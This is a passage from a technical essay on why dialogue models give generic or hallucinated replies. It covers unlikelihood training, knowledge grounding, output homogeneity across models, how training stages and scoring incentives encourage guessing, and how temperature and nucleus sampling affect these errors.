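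Unlikelihood training directly discourages unwanted replies by adding a penalty of −log(1 − *p*) for a word or phrase that the model should avoid, where *p* is the probability the model gives it. The penalty is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and only 0.01 when *p* is 0.01, so it mainly affects unwanted words and phrases that the model is already likely to produce. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reports that models trained this way repeated themselves less, copied less from the conversation and used more rare words, which brought their word use closer to that of people. The method also reduced contradictions when the training data included labelled examples of them.

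*Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019) applies a related idea to what it calls the frequent response problem, in which a model gives the same reply to too many messages. The paper treats this as only part of the generic-reply problem. That seems right, because making "I don't know" less likely makes other replies more likely, and without a further training signal, the model may switch to another generic reply, such as "I'm not sure".

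### Adding outside knowledge

All of these methods change how a model chooses among replies it could already produce. Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2017), in *A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model*, tried to give the model new information to use in its replies. They collected 23 million general Twitter conversations and about a million that mentioned a business with reviews on Foursquare, where customers leave tips about places such as restaurants. They excluded replies written by the businesses themselves. The system took search words from the conversation and retrieved matching tips for the model to use (described in the survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, 2018). It could therefore draw on a large body of non-conversational text, which is much easier to find than conversations about any particular restaurant.

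*A Hybrid Retrieval-Generation Neural Conversation Model* (2019) reports that a model given extra knowledge produced more informative replies than a plain model. The paper's own system, which ranked both retrieved and generated replies, did better still on the same data in automatic and human evaluations. Evidently, extra knowledge left plenty of room for improvement in how the system chose its reply.

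The 100-reply example suggests why models can give generic replies even when they have relevant knowledge. Suppose people see a tip praising a restaurant's noodles, and only 5 give the bland reply while 95 mention the noodles in 95 different ways. The average reply is now more informative, but the bland one is still the most probable, at 5% against about 1% for each of the others. An informative reply overtakes it only if enough people use the same wording. The source text supplies such a wording, which may be one reason knowledge-grounded models so often copy their passages. A reply can also be informative without being faithful to the source, for example if it mentions the noodles but adds a price that appears in no tip.

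### Similar answers that are not empty

Today's assistants rarely fall back on "I don't know much about that". The more common complaint is that they give everyone the same answer. A reader can recognize an empty reply, such as "Tell me more", on its own, but can notice sameness only by comparing several answers, each of which may be detailed and well written.

A model's output can become less varied in meaning even as its wording becomes more varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared stories from a base model, which had only been through pretraining, with stories from its fully trained versions. The fully trained versions' stories had about 63% less variety in meaning, yet a language-model judge preferred them more than 97% of the time. For one version, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so a check based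 on repeated phrases would have shown an improvement.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots. They converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, starting "Empower Your Journey".

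Jiang and colleagues' reference value of 0.1 to 0.2, which makes these numbers look striking, comes from random pairs of answers. Such pairs usually answer different requests, so they would be dissimilar however creative the models were. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a stricter comparison, using pairs of the original models' answers that respond to the same request but express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Depending on how the ideas were separated, 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in the original study under a sampling method meant to add variety. The original study's share is roughly two to three times as high, so some convergence remains.

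Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, in which metaphors about time supposedly formed two clusters, rivers and weavers. Of the answers they examined in the original data, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. One idea dominated and many others were rare, which is arguably stronger evidence of sameness than two clusters would be. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and the study had no human answers for comparison.

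Two later studies partly fill that gap. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw et al., 2026) compared 23 models with volunteers who answered the same 390 prompts in 13 languages. Answers from two different people had an average similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.75 for two different models and 0.86 for two answers from one model. Different models were more alike than different people in every language except Basque. However, there were only about three human answers per prompt, and the models' answers were four times as long. Answers from the same model were still more alike than answers from different people when the study cut all answers to the same maximum length and compared only strings of letters, but it did not repeat this check for different models.

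*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoided embeddings by asking 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories. Oak made up 95% of the answers for "a tree", but only 31% of people named it first in an older survey. The models' most common answer had a larger share than people's in 18 of the 20 shared categories. When asked to "pick a word", the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The human survey asked US undergraduates for lists in around 2004, so the comparison isn't exact, but I would not expect the wording of the question to explain differences as large as the one for trees.

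Asking for something unusual doesn't fully solve the problem. In an earlier round with 44 models, asking for "an unusual fruit" tripled the number of different fruits, but 44% of the answers were durian. Similarly, Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for original metaphors made the embeddings more varied and the most common idea less dominant, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

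A model that answers from a source passage should often give the same reply to different people. For example, everyone who asks when Henry was born should get the same year. An uninformative reply, however, is a failure in almost any conversation where the passage contains relevant information. Repetition and lack of information are therefore different problems, and making replies more varied may not make them more informative.

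### Where the convergence begins

After pretraining, developers usually train an assistant on example answers (instruction tuning) and then on comparisons of better and worse answers (preference training). Many also add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Researchers disagree about which stage makes the answers more alike.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) attributes generic replies to the training that follows pretraining. It compares the base and assistant versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions, with ten answers per question from each. All ten answers fell into a single group for 1% of the questions with the base model and 28.5% with the assistant version. Because the comparison covers all the later training stages at once, it can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training.

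Karouzos and colleagues could separate the effects of each training stage because Olmo 3's developers released the model after every stage. The reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's variety in meaning during instruction tuning and another 4% in preference training. The chat version was 38% below the base model after instruction tuning and lost a further 23% in preference training. The two differed mainly in their data, since the reasoning version learned from examples by only two other models, while the chat version used a broader mixture. However, the chat version started from the reasoning version's weights, so its 38% figure reflects a partial recovery from a larger loss. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that convergence is not inevitable, and that some models are more varied than the human text they should match.

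Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the problem to pretraining. They gave a base version of Llama 3.1 the opening "Sure! Happy to help" followed by the start of a metaphor about time, and 87% of its completions compared time to a river. When they fine-tuned the same base model on about 1,000 examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich, it kept writing about rivers. However, a single example of an already popular comparison made that comparison more common.

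Fortier and colleagues' model learned an implausible comparison after five to seven copies, so their conclusion that instruction tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it is too strong. Parikh's results suggest a mixed account. In one Olmo model, the base version already ranked the most popular answer first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories. Instruction tuning left this share unchanged but gave those answers more probability. But the base version never produced "serendipity" in about 200 attempts, and after instruction tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%. Training data can clearly add some new favourites. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story about a character named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data.

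Preference training can sharpen these favourites further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who rate answers have a typicality bias, meaning that they prefer familiar text even when it is no better. They describe the reward for an answer *y* to a request *x* as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon$$

where *r*<sub>true</sub> is the answer's real quality, *p*<sub>base</sub> is its probability under the base model, α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise. They estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness. It came out at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, so raters did favour the more typical answer. This isn't conclusive, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more typical.

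Standard preference training maximises the reward while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to the base version. The best solution under these rules is

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive bias makes γ greater than 1, which makes already common answers more likely and the rest less likely. If γ is 2 and the 100 replies from the earlier example are all equally good, squaring the probabilities gives 0.01 for the bland reply and 0.009 for the 90 others combined. After normalizing, the bland reply's probability rises from 10% to 53%.

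Raters probably prefer an informative reply to "I don't know much about that". If this preference multiplies each informative reply's weight by 20, the bland reply's probability falls back to about 5%. But the sharpening still applies among the informative replies, so one that started out five times as likely as another ends up 25 times as likely. This could explain why assistants' replies have become both less empty and more alike.

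Typicality bias can't fully explain the convergence, since much of it appears before preference training. The bias could still enter earlier, through training examples that developers often take from other assistants that have already had preference training. It also doesn't permanently remove the alternatives. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers instead of one, with a probability for each, variety in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

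## Why models state things the source does not support

Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate human replies, and the human replies in the standard datasets often go beyond the source passage. To measure how often, Dziri and colleagues asked two students with a linguistics background to sort 200 training replies from each dataset into the five classes of reply. The two agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 on Wizard of Wikipedia, 0.85 on CMU-DoG and 0.83 on Topical-Chat (1 is perfect agreement).

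The audit found unsupported content in 62.0% of the Wizard of Wikipedia replies, 66.5% of the CMU-DoG replies and 63.9% of the Topical-Chat replies. In Wizard of Wikipedia, 42.3% of all replies mixed unsupported content with content from the passage, and 19.7% were wholly hallucinated. In CMU-DoG, 61.4% were wholly hallucinated. The difference is probably because a wizard selected a source sentence before typing, while a CMU-DoG worker had one long document for several turns. The audit left out turns in which the wizard had selected no sentence, so the Wizard of Wikipedia figures cover only replies that were meant to have a source.

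Four crowd workers, who had passed a 14-question test and a pilot round, then labelled 4,000 Wizard of Wikipedia replies and found unsupported content in 74.4%. The 12-point difference from the linguists' result is too large to be chance in a sample of 200, so the workers probably applied the labels more strictly. They also agreed with one another less than the linguists did, with a kappa of 0.75 on 500 replies that three of them labelled.

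Dziri and colleagues also recorded the purpose of each reply, such as asking a question, giving advice or providing objective information. "Disclosure", meaning the speaker's own opinions, feelings or experiences, made up 50.9% of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in Topical-Chat. Unsupported facts, true or false, were also common. In one example, the passage described how science fiction explores the consequences of innovation, and the wizard recommended the television series *Fringe* as "incredibly well written". The passage doesn't support the praise or the implied claim about what the series covers.

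### When the unsupported part is an opinion

Kamei, Shiono and colleagues (2024) argue in *Detecting Response Generation Not Requiring Factual Judgment* that a chatbot does not need a source for everything it writes, because opinions and feelings keep a conversation going. It seems odd, for example, to count praise for a television series as an error. They propose removing such sentences first and checking only the rest for hallucinations.

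To see how many sentences this would exempt, they split replies from FaithDial into sentences, had three workers label each one, and kept the 1,317 on which at least two agreed. Opinions and personal experiences made up 41.0%, agreement and feedback 10.7%, and suggestions 8.4%, so about 60% of the sentences needed no fact-check by this standard. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 1,000 of the sentences, sorted new ones with 88% accuracy. GPT-4 without fine-tuning scored 58%, about the same as exempting every sentence would.

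Dziri and colleagues accept that people naturally share opinions, but point out that people in these datasets often do so instead of using the passage. Even excusing all such disclosure in Wizard of Wikipedia would leave roughly 30% of the replies counted as hallucinated, although some of these contain irrelevant questions or advice rather than facts.

A more serious problem is that a language model usually can't report a personal experience truthfully, as a person can. When a speaker asked about cinematography, the GPT-2 model in the audit replied, "I've been doing the art of photography for over 15 years now." This is false, but the labelling scheme of Kamei and colleagues would exempt it as personal experience. One sentence that their workers exempted began, "My symptoms for low back pain usually improve within a few weeks". A reader could take this as medical evidence, and it would be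 made up if a model wrote it. The fine-tuned classifier marked it for checking, which counted as a mistake. It would make more sense to exempt opinions about the topic but not invented experiences.

### Do models hallucinate more than people?

If a model only reproduced its training data, it would hallucinate about as often as the people who wrote the replies. Dziri and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three models on each dataset. GPT-2 received the passage and conversation as a single text. DoHA, which builds on BART, processed the two separately. The third was GPT-2 with control tokens, extra labels in its input that steer it towards objective, supported replies. The same two linguists labelled 200 replies from each model on each dataset.

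The results for Wizard of Wikipedia are below, in percent. The five classes cover every reply, so the generic share is 100 minus the sum of the other four.

| | Wholly hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Faithful | Copying | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.7 | 42.3 | 24.1 | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| GPT-2 | 66.0 | 15.2 | 11.7 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| DoHA | 39.6 | 28.9 | 12.7 | 7.1 | 11.7 |
| Control tokens | 31.0 | 5.0 | 19.5 | 42.0 | 2.5 |

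The overall hallucination rate was 81.2% for GPT-2, 68.5% for DoHA and 36.0% for the control-token model, compared with 62.0% for people. The paper's table shows that GPT-2's overall rate was 19.2 points higher than people's, although the text describes this as a rise in full hallucination. Full hallucination was more than three times as common in GPT-2's replies as in people's, while partial hallucination was almost two-thirds less common. People often combined a fact from the passage with an opinion, but GPT-2 mostly left out the fact.

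This comparison is limited because people and models were answering different messages. The human replies came from the training data and the models' replies from the test data. With 200 replies on each side, a difference of less than about nine points could also easily be chance. GPT-2's increases were larger than that on all three datasets (15.0 points on CMU-DoG and 15.1 on Topical-Chat), but DoHA's was larger only on Topical-Chat. Using the crowd workers' estimate of 74.4% would reduce GPT-2's increase on Wizard of Wikipedia to about seven points and put DoHA's rate below people's, although those workers did not label any of the models' replies. GPT-2 probably did amplify hallucination, but the evidence does not support the conclusion that these models generally do.

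GPT-2 wrote slightly fewer generic replies than the people it learned from on all three datasets, mainly because it wrote unsupported content instead. The control-token model reduced both generic and hallucinated replies on Wizard of Wikipedia, but copying replies made up 42.0% of its output. Its share of faithful replies that also answered the other speaker was 19.5%, higher than GPT-2's but lower than people's.

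Dziri and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model might produce more hallucinations than its training data contains. Early errors may lead to later ones, the training loss may handle noisy examples badly, random sampling may pick unsupported words, and the model may carry over biases from pretraining. They left all of these for future work.

### Errors that lead to more errors

During fine-tuning, a model predicts each word of a reply from the words the person wrote before it, a method called teacher forcing. When generating a reply, the model has to predict each word from its own previous words, which may already contain a mistake. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. For example, once GPT-2 has written "I've been doing", the most natural continuation is a claim about a personal past, which no Wikipedia passage can support.

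Errors can also carry over from one turn to the next. When Das and colleagues had people examine GPT-2's replies, 21.1% of those written with greedy decoding contained a hallucination, and the annotators attributed 4.0% to wrong names earlier in the conversation. With nucleus sampling at *p* = 0.9, the figures were 31.6% and 3.7%. Most hallucinations therefore had some other cause, though annotators can only guess whether an earlier error caused a later one.

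Models can state false claims to justify an answer they have already given, even when they can recognise those claims as false. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote questions for which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then a false explanation to support it. When asked about the false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%.

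*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measures the same effect within longer answers. It compares how likely a claim is to be unsupported after an unsupported claim with how likely it is after a supported one. Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the ratio of the first probability to the second rose with size from 1.28 to 2.85. This is partly because some topics are hard throughout. Among answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the ratio ranged from 1.08 to 1.71.

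The study's conclusion that the difficulty of the topic can't explain the effect goes slightly too far, because a model might be accurate about a footballer's career but not his childhood, and the errors about his childhood would then cluster without causing one another. However, the ratio stayed above 1 even though leaving out answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong tends to lower it.

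*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) summarises related work on long conversations, which suggests that models rely too heavily on their own earlier turns. In one case, researchers could sometimes remove all of those turns without making the conversation worse. Not every error persists, however. *HalluHard* (2026) reports that GPT-5 later repeated only 16 of 299 false references from the first turn. There is good evidence that errors can cause further errors, but it is still a conjecture that teacher forcing made GPT-2 hallucinate more than people.

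### How the loss treats unsupported words

Cross-entropy loss pushes hardest on the words to which a model gives the lowest probability. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of *p*, a training step raises that word's score in proportion to 1 − *p*. Suppose a person wrote "Thierry Henry was born in 1977 and he's the best there is". The passage contains 1977, so the model might give it a probability of 0.9, which makes the push 0.1. The passage gives no hint of "best", so the model might give that word a probability of 0.02, which makes the push 0.98, almost ten times as large as for the supported word.

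This alone would not make a model hallucinate more than people do, because the pushes balance out once the model's probabilities match how often people use each word. But a model with limited capacity and data can't match them exactly, and some mismatches raise the loss much more than others. If a model puts half of its probability on replies that nobody would write, every real reply becomes half as likely and the average loss rises by 0.69. If it instead makes one real reply in ten a billion times less likely than it should be, the average loss rises by 2.07. Spreading probability too widely therefore tends to raise the loss less than missing something a person might write. Sampling from these probabilities can then produce a reply that neither the passage nor any person would support.

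Dziri and colleagues cite evidence for this problem from summarisation rather than dialogue. The evidence that training examples matter is stronger. In the FaithDial evaluation, T5 trained on corrected replies hallucinated less than half as often as T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Thulke and colleagues, which found that models with retrieval became more faithful when the researchers removed training examples that their sources did not support. These results show that unsupported examples cause hallucinations, but not that the loss causes additional ones.

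### When stored knowledge competes with the passage

A model can also take facts from its weights when it should use the passage. *A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2024) argues that this is most likely when the passage doesn't fit the conversation or contains irrelevant details. If someone asks when Henry was born and the search system returns a passage about his years at Arsenal, the model still has to reply, and the passage brings up many related facts about him. The model may then give a year from its weights or attach a date in the passage to the wrong event.

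Yu and colleagues describe this with a causal diagram. The conversation affects the reply directly, and also indirectly by influencing which passage the system retrieves. A bad passage can therefore pull the reply away from what the other speaker asked. They argue that the direct effect should count for more, so that the model uses the question to judge which parts of the passage are relevant.

This account is plausible, but they tested it through a decoding method based on the diagram, and such a method can reduce hallucinations even if the diagnosis behind it is wrong. A more direct test would change one fact in a passage, such as Henry's birth year, and count how often the model gave the altered year and how often the real one. A reply with the real year would also be factual but unfaithful to the passage, and Yu and colleagues would not count it as a hallucination because they define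 hallucination as a conflict with the facts.

Parametric knowledge also can't explain replies that invent a personal experience, such as GPT-2's 15 years of photography, because there was no such fact to store. The model more likely learned a common way of talking about hobbies. An audit that separated invented experiences from incorrectly recalled facts would help show how much each contributes to unsupported replies.

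### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

When a wizard adds a fact that isn't in the passage, the training example requires the model to produce it from memory. If the model didn't learn the fact in pretraining, the example may teach it to state things it has no basis for. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this concern with short factual questions and no source passages.

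The researchers first tested which questions PaLM 2-S, a Google model, could already answer correctly. They prompted it with each question alongside ten different sets of four example questions and answers, and for each set they collected one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They called a fact "unknown" if none of these answers was correct, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

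The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped the training at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model hadn't learned most of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it did worse on the test questions than a model trained on the known facts alone. A simple formula described the results well:

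$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here |*D*| is the number of training examples, and the two *N*s are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half the examples are unknown, a model that has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones would have an accuracy of about 40.6%. This would fall to 36.4% once it learned the unknown ones too.

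The model also got worse at recalling facts it had known well. When all the training examples were unknown, accuracy on the best-known facts was 95.6% with early stopping but only 55.8% after 50 passes. With early stopping, overall accuracy was higher after training on facts the model had previously got right only some of the time (43.6%) than after training on the best-known facts alone (40.5%), apparently because the less certain examples helped it answer similarly uncertain questions.

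Researchers still disagree about why learning new facts makes models hallucinate. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compare three explanations: the model learns to answer whether or not it knows, it runs out of capacity to store facts, or new facts interfere with similar old ones. They reproduced the effect in a small Qwen model, whose accuracy on facts it had known well peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned unknown facts. There was no such fall when the training data contained only known facts.

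To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers invented places and assigned each one to a country. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. Learning a million places with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million random codes lowered it by at most 4. If the model had learned to answer whether or not it knew, or had run out of capacity, both kinds of name should have done similar damage, so the results fit interference better. Names made partly of random characters fell in between, as one would expect if similarity matters.

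Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which each subject and each answer has a vector. If the model learns a new fact with subject vector *k*<sub>new</sub> and answer vector *u*<sub>a</sub>, the score of any answer *y* to a question about an old subject changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

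where η is the learning rate and *ū* is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also makes "Greece" a more likely answer for Milan, because the model represents both as cities. A random code has a less similar vector, so the same lesson has less effect on Milan.

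This is good evidence that interference causes forgetting, but it doesn't rule out learned guessing. Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the model had known before, and guessing would mostly show up on questions it had never been able to answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two studies that did find changes on such questions. In one, answers to unfamiliar questions imitated the training answers for unknown facts. In the other, newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts.

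Becker and colleagues provide further evidence for learned guessing. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on general instructions, and varied only whether the claims in the training answers were known to the base model. They then asked for biographies of 500 people:

| Known claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
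| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The model trained on known claims seems to have learned when to decline, since it saw no more refusals than the other two models. All three training sets contained 302. The models trained on 50% and 0% known claims were about equally accurate, which suggests that a moderate number of unknown claims may be enough to encourage guessing. However, the training answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims at 100% and 12.6 at 0%.

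The more cautious model made fewer false claims than the 50% version, but also over a third fewer supported ones. This resembles the trade-off between hallucinated and generic replies, although "I don't know" is a good answer about a person the model knows nothing about. On the same study's biography and general-knowledge tests, nearly all of a closely related model's refusals were about subjects on which ordinary fine-tuning had produced hallucinations.

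Fine-tuning can also produce answers that are both generic and hallucinated. *PRISM* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Ghosal and colleagues in which training on little-known facts made models attend less to the subject of a question. The models then gave plausible answers that would suit many subjects, even when they had stored the correct answer. For instance, a model might call any obscure footballer a striker. Such an answer looks specific, so a check for vague wording would miss it.

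None of these experiments gave the model a source passage. In knowledge-grounded dialogue, the model can copy supported facts from the passage even if it didn't already know them, so only the unsupported parts of the training replies should do this kind of harm. Those parts are common, so the effect could be substantial, but this is an inference.

### Why guessing pays

A model can make false statements even if every sentence in its training data is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show this by comparing writing with a simpler task: deciding whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half of the statements are true and half are randomly chosen errors. Any language model can take this test if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors.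 They then prove that

$$\text{error rate when writing} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{error rate on the test} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is, which they argue is small after pretraining. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so if the birthday isn't in the training data, the model can only guess on the test, and its error rate there is close to one half. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny, and the error rate when writing is close to 1. A related result concerns facts that appear exactly once in the training data. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

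A model could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but its output would match its training text poorly. Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. These proofs formalize the conflict between accuracy and variety. They apply less directly when the model has a source passage, because it can take the answer from the passage instead of inferring it from patterns in its training data.

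Later training could teach models to admit uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage it. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing a birthday correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns none. If a wrong answer instead lost one point and "I don't know" still earned none, guessing would lose 0.6 points on average and the model would do better to abstain. Developers who select models by the first scoring rule will therefore tend to select models that guess.

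The argument is about incentives, so it doesn't show how much hallucination this scoring causes. But some measures of knowledge-grounded dialogue have the same problem. Knowledge F1, for instance, gave the hallucinated reply about Henry a higher score than the generic one. A reply saying that the passage doesn't contain the answer would score close to zero, unless it repeated words from the passage.

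### More confident errors after fine-tuning

An application could catch many of a model's errors if the model gave its guesses a low probability. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Alignment Paradox* that training after pretraining can make this harder. They gave 22,267 factual questions to five base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and to the fully trained assistant version of each. They measured a model's confidence in an answer by the geometric mean of the answer's word probabilities, and counted wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95.

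The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors, and the assistants made between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many within each pair. The chat format explained part of this increase, but when Huang and colleagues gave three of the assistants the same bare question format as the base models, those assistants still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors. When the researchers sampled again, the models repeated the same wrong name for 68% of the errors.

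In one Llama model, whose developers had released every stage of training, confidence became a worse guide to accuracy as training progressed. The model made 63 confident errors as a base model, 258 after instruction tuning, 621 after preference training and 852 after reinforcement learning. Confident errors increased about 14-fold, but their share of all confident answers only roughly tripled, from about 4% to 13%, because confident correct answers also became more common.

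The paper's accuracy figures are less reliable. Its main results show Mistral-7B's accuracy falling from 52.3% to 41.6% after the later training, but its breakdown by dataset shows it rising on both datasets. Some counts of confident errors also differ, but they rise sharply in every version, so the main finding probably holds. It's unclear whether the assistants were also wrong more often.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback on hallucination as still debated, and Becker and colleagues' results seem to contradict Huang and colleagues'. For Olmo 3, the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 30.7% after instruction tuning to 45.7% after preference training and 51.8% after reinforcement learning. But refusals also rose, from 9 out of 500 to 200 and then 229. On a second test, where the model rarely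 refused, the supported share hardly changed. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from refusing to write about unfamiliar people. Huang and colleagues asked for "only the entity name", which left the models little room to refuse. The same training could make a model better at refusing when the prompt allows it, but also more confident in its errors when it has to answer.

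## What temperature and other sampling settings do

Sampling settings control how often a model chooses less probable words. Adjusting them is the easiest remedy for generic and hallucinated replies because it doesn't require retraining the model. A low temperature reduces random mistakes but can make stock replies more common.

### How the settings change the probabilities

Before a model picks a word, it computes a score for every word in its vocabulary, called a logit. The temperature *T* divides each logit *z* before the model turns the logits into probabilities:

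$$p_T(w) = \frac{\exp(z_w/T)}{\sum_{v}\exp(z_v/T)} = \frac{p(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_{v} p(v)^{1/T}}$$

Here *p*(*w*) is the word's probability at temperature 1, and the sums run over the whole vocabulary. If one word is 60 times as probable as another at temperature 1, it is 3,600 times as probable at 0.5 and only about 15 times as probable at 1.5. As *T* approaches 0, the most probable word's probability approaches 1, which is why temperature 0 means greedy decoding. Temperature never changes how the words rank by probability.

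Top-*k* and nucleus sampling instead restrict the draw to a set *S* of the most probable words and rescale their probabilities:

$$p_S(w) = \frac{p(w)}{\sum_{v \in S} p(v)} \;\text{ if } w \in S, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

In top-*k* sampling, *S* is the *k* most probable words. In nucleus sampling, also called top-*p* sampling, *S* is the smallest set of top words whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, *p*. Nucleus sampling at *p* = 0.9 therefore discards the least probable words, which together hold at most a tenth of the probability.

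The number of words in a nucleus varies with the model's probabilities, whereas top-*k* sampling always keeps *k* words. If a model gives 1977 a probability of 0.95 after "Thierry Henry was born in", a nucleus at 0.9 contains only 1977, but top-10 sampling also keeps nine wrong candidates. At the start of a reply, where hundreds of words might be suitable, a nucleus at 0.9 could contain most of them. Developers often combine the settings, usually by applying the temperature first and then removing the least likely words.

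### A bland reply and a birth year

In the earlier example, 10 of 100 people gave the same bland reply and the other 90 each gave a different informative one. If the model picks a whole reply in one step, the bland reply has a 10% chance at temperature 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, as in the earlier calculation for preference training, so the bland reply's chance rises to 53%, and at 0.25 it rises to 99%.

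The same sharpening helps when the right answer is the most probable one. Suppose a model gives the correct birth year a probability of 0.6 and 40 wrong years 0.01 each. It gets the year wrong 40% of the time at temperature 1 and about 1% of the time at 0.5. At 1.5 the error rate is 72%, because each of the 40 wrong years gains probability.

Suppose a wrong year has a probability of 0.5, the right year has 0.3, and 20 other wrong years have 0.01 each. Lowering the temperature towards 0 makes the error certain. Raising it doesn't help much either, because the right year gets at most about a third of the probability at any temperature. The table shows how often each setting produces the bland reply or a wrong year.

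| Setting | Bland reply | Wrong year, when the right year leads | Wrong year, when a wrong year leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.5 | 5% | 72% | 78% |
| Temperature 1 | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 23% | 10% | 69% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 53% | 1% | 74% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 99% | under 0.1% | 89% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Top-10 at temperature 1 | 53% | 13% | 66% |
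| Nucleus at *p* = 0.9, temperature 1 | 11% | 33% | 67% |

A low temperature removes only errors that are less probable than the right answer. It makes the model's most probable answer more common, whether that answer is right, wrong or bland. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 affects the bland reply least, but it also leaves most of the wrong years in place. Each wrong year is as probable as a good informative reply, so no cut-off based on probability alone can remove the wrong years and keep the good replies.

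Real models apply the temperature to one word at a time, which can change the bland reply's chance. Suppose the bland reply starts with "I" and all 90 informative replies start with "The". The first word is then "The" with probability 0.9, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the bland reply's chance to about 1%. If all the replies start with different words, the figures in the table hold. Real conversations fall between these two cases, so lowering the temperature word by word should favour stock replies less strongly than the table suggests. This is one reason greedy decoding can be less bland than a thorough search for the most probable whole reply.

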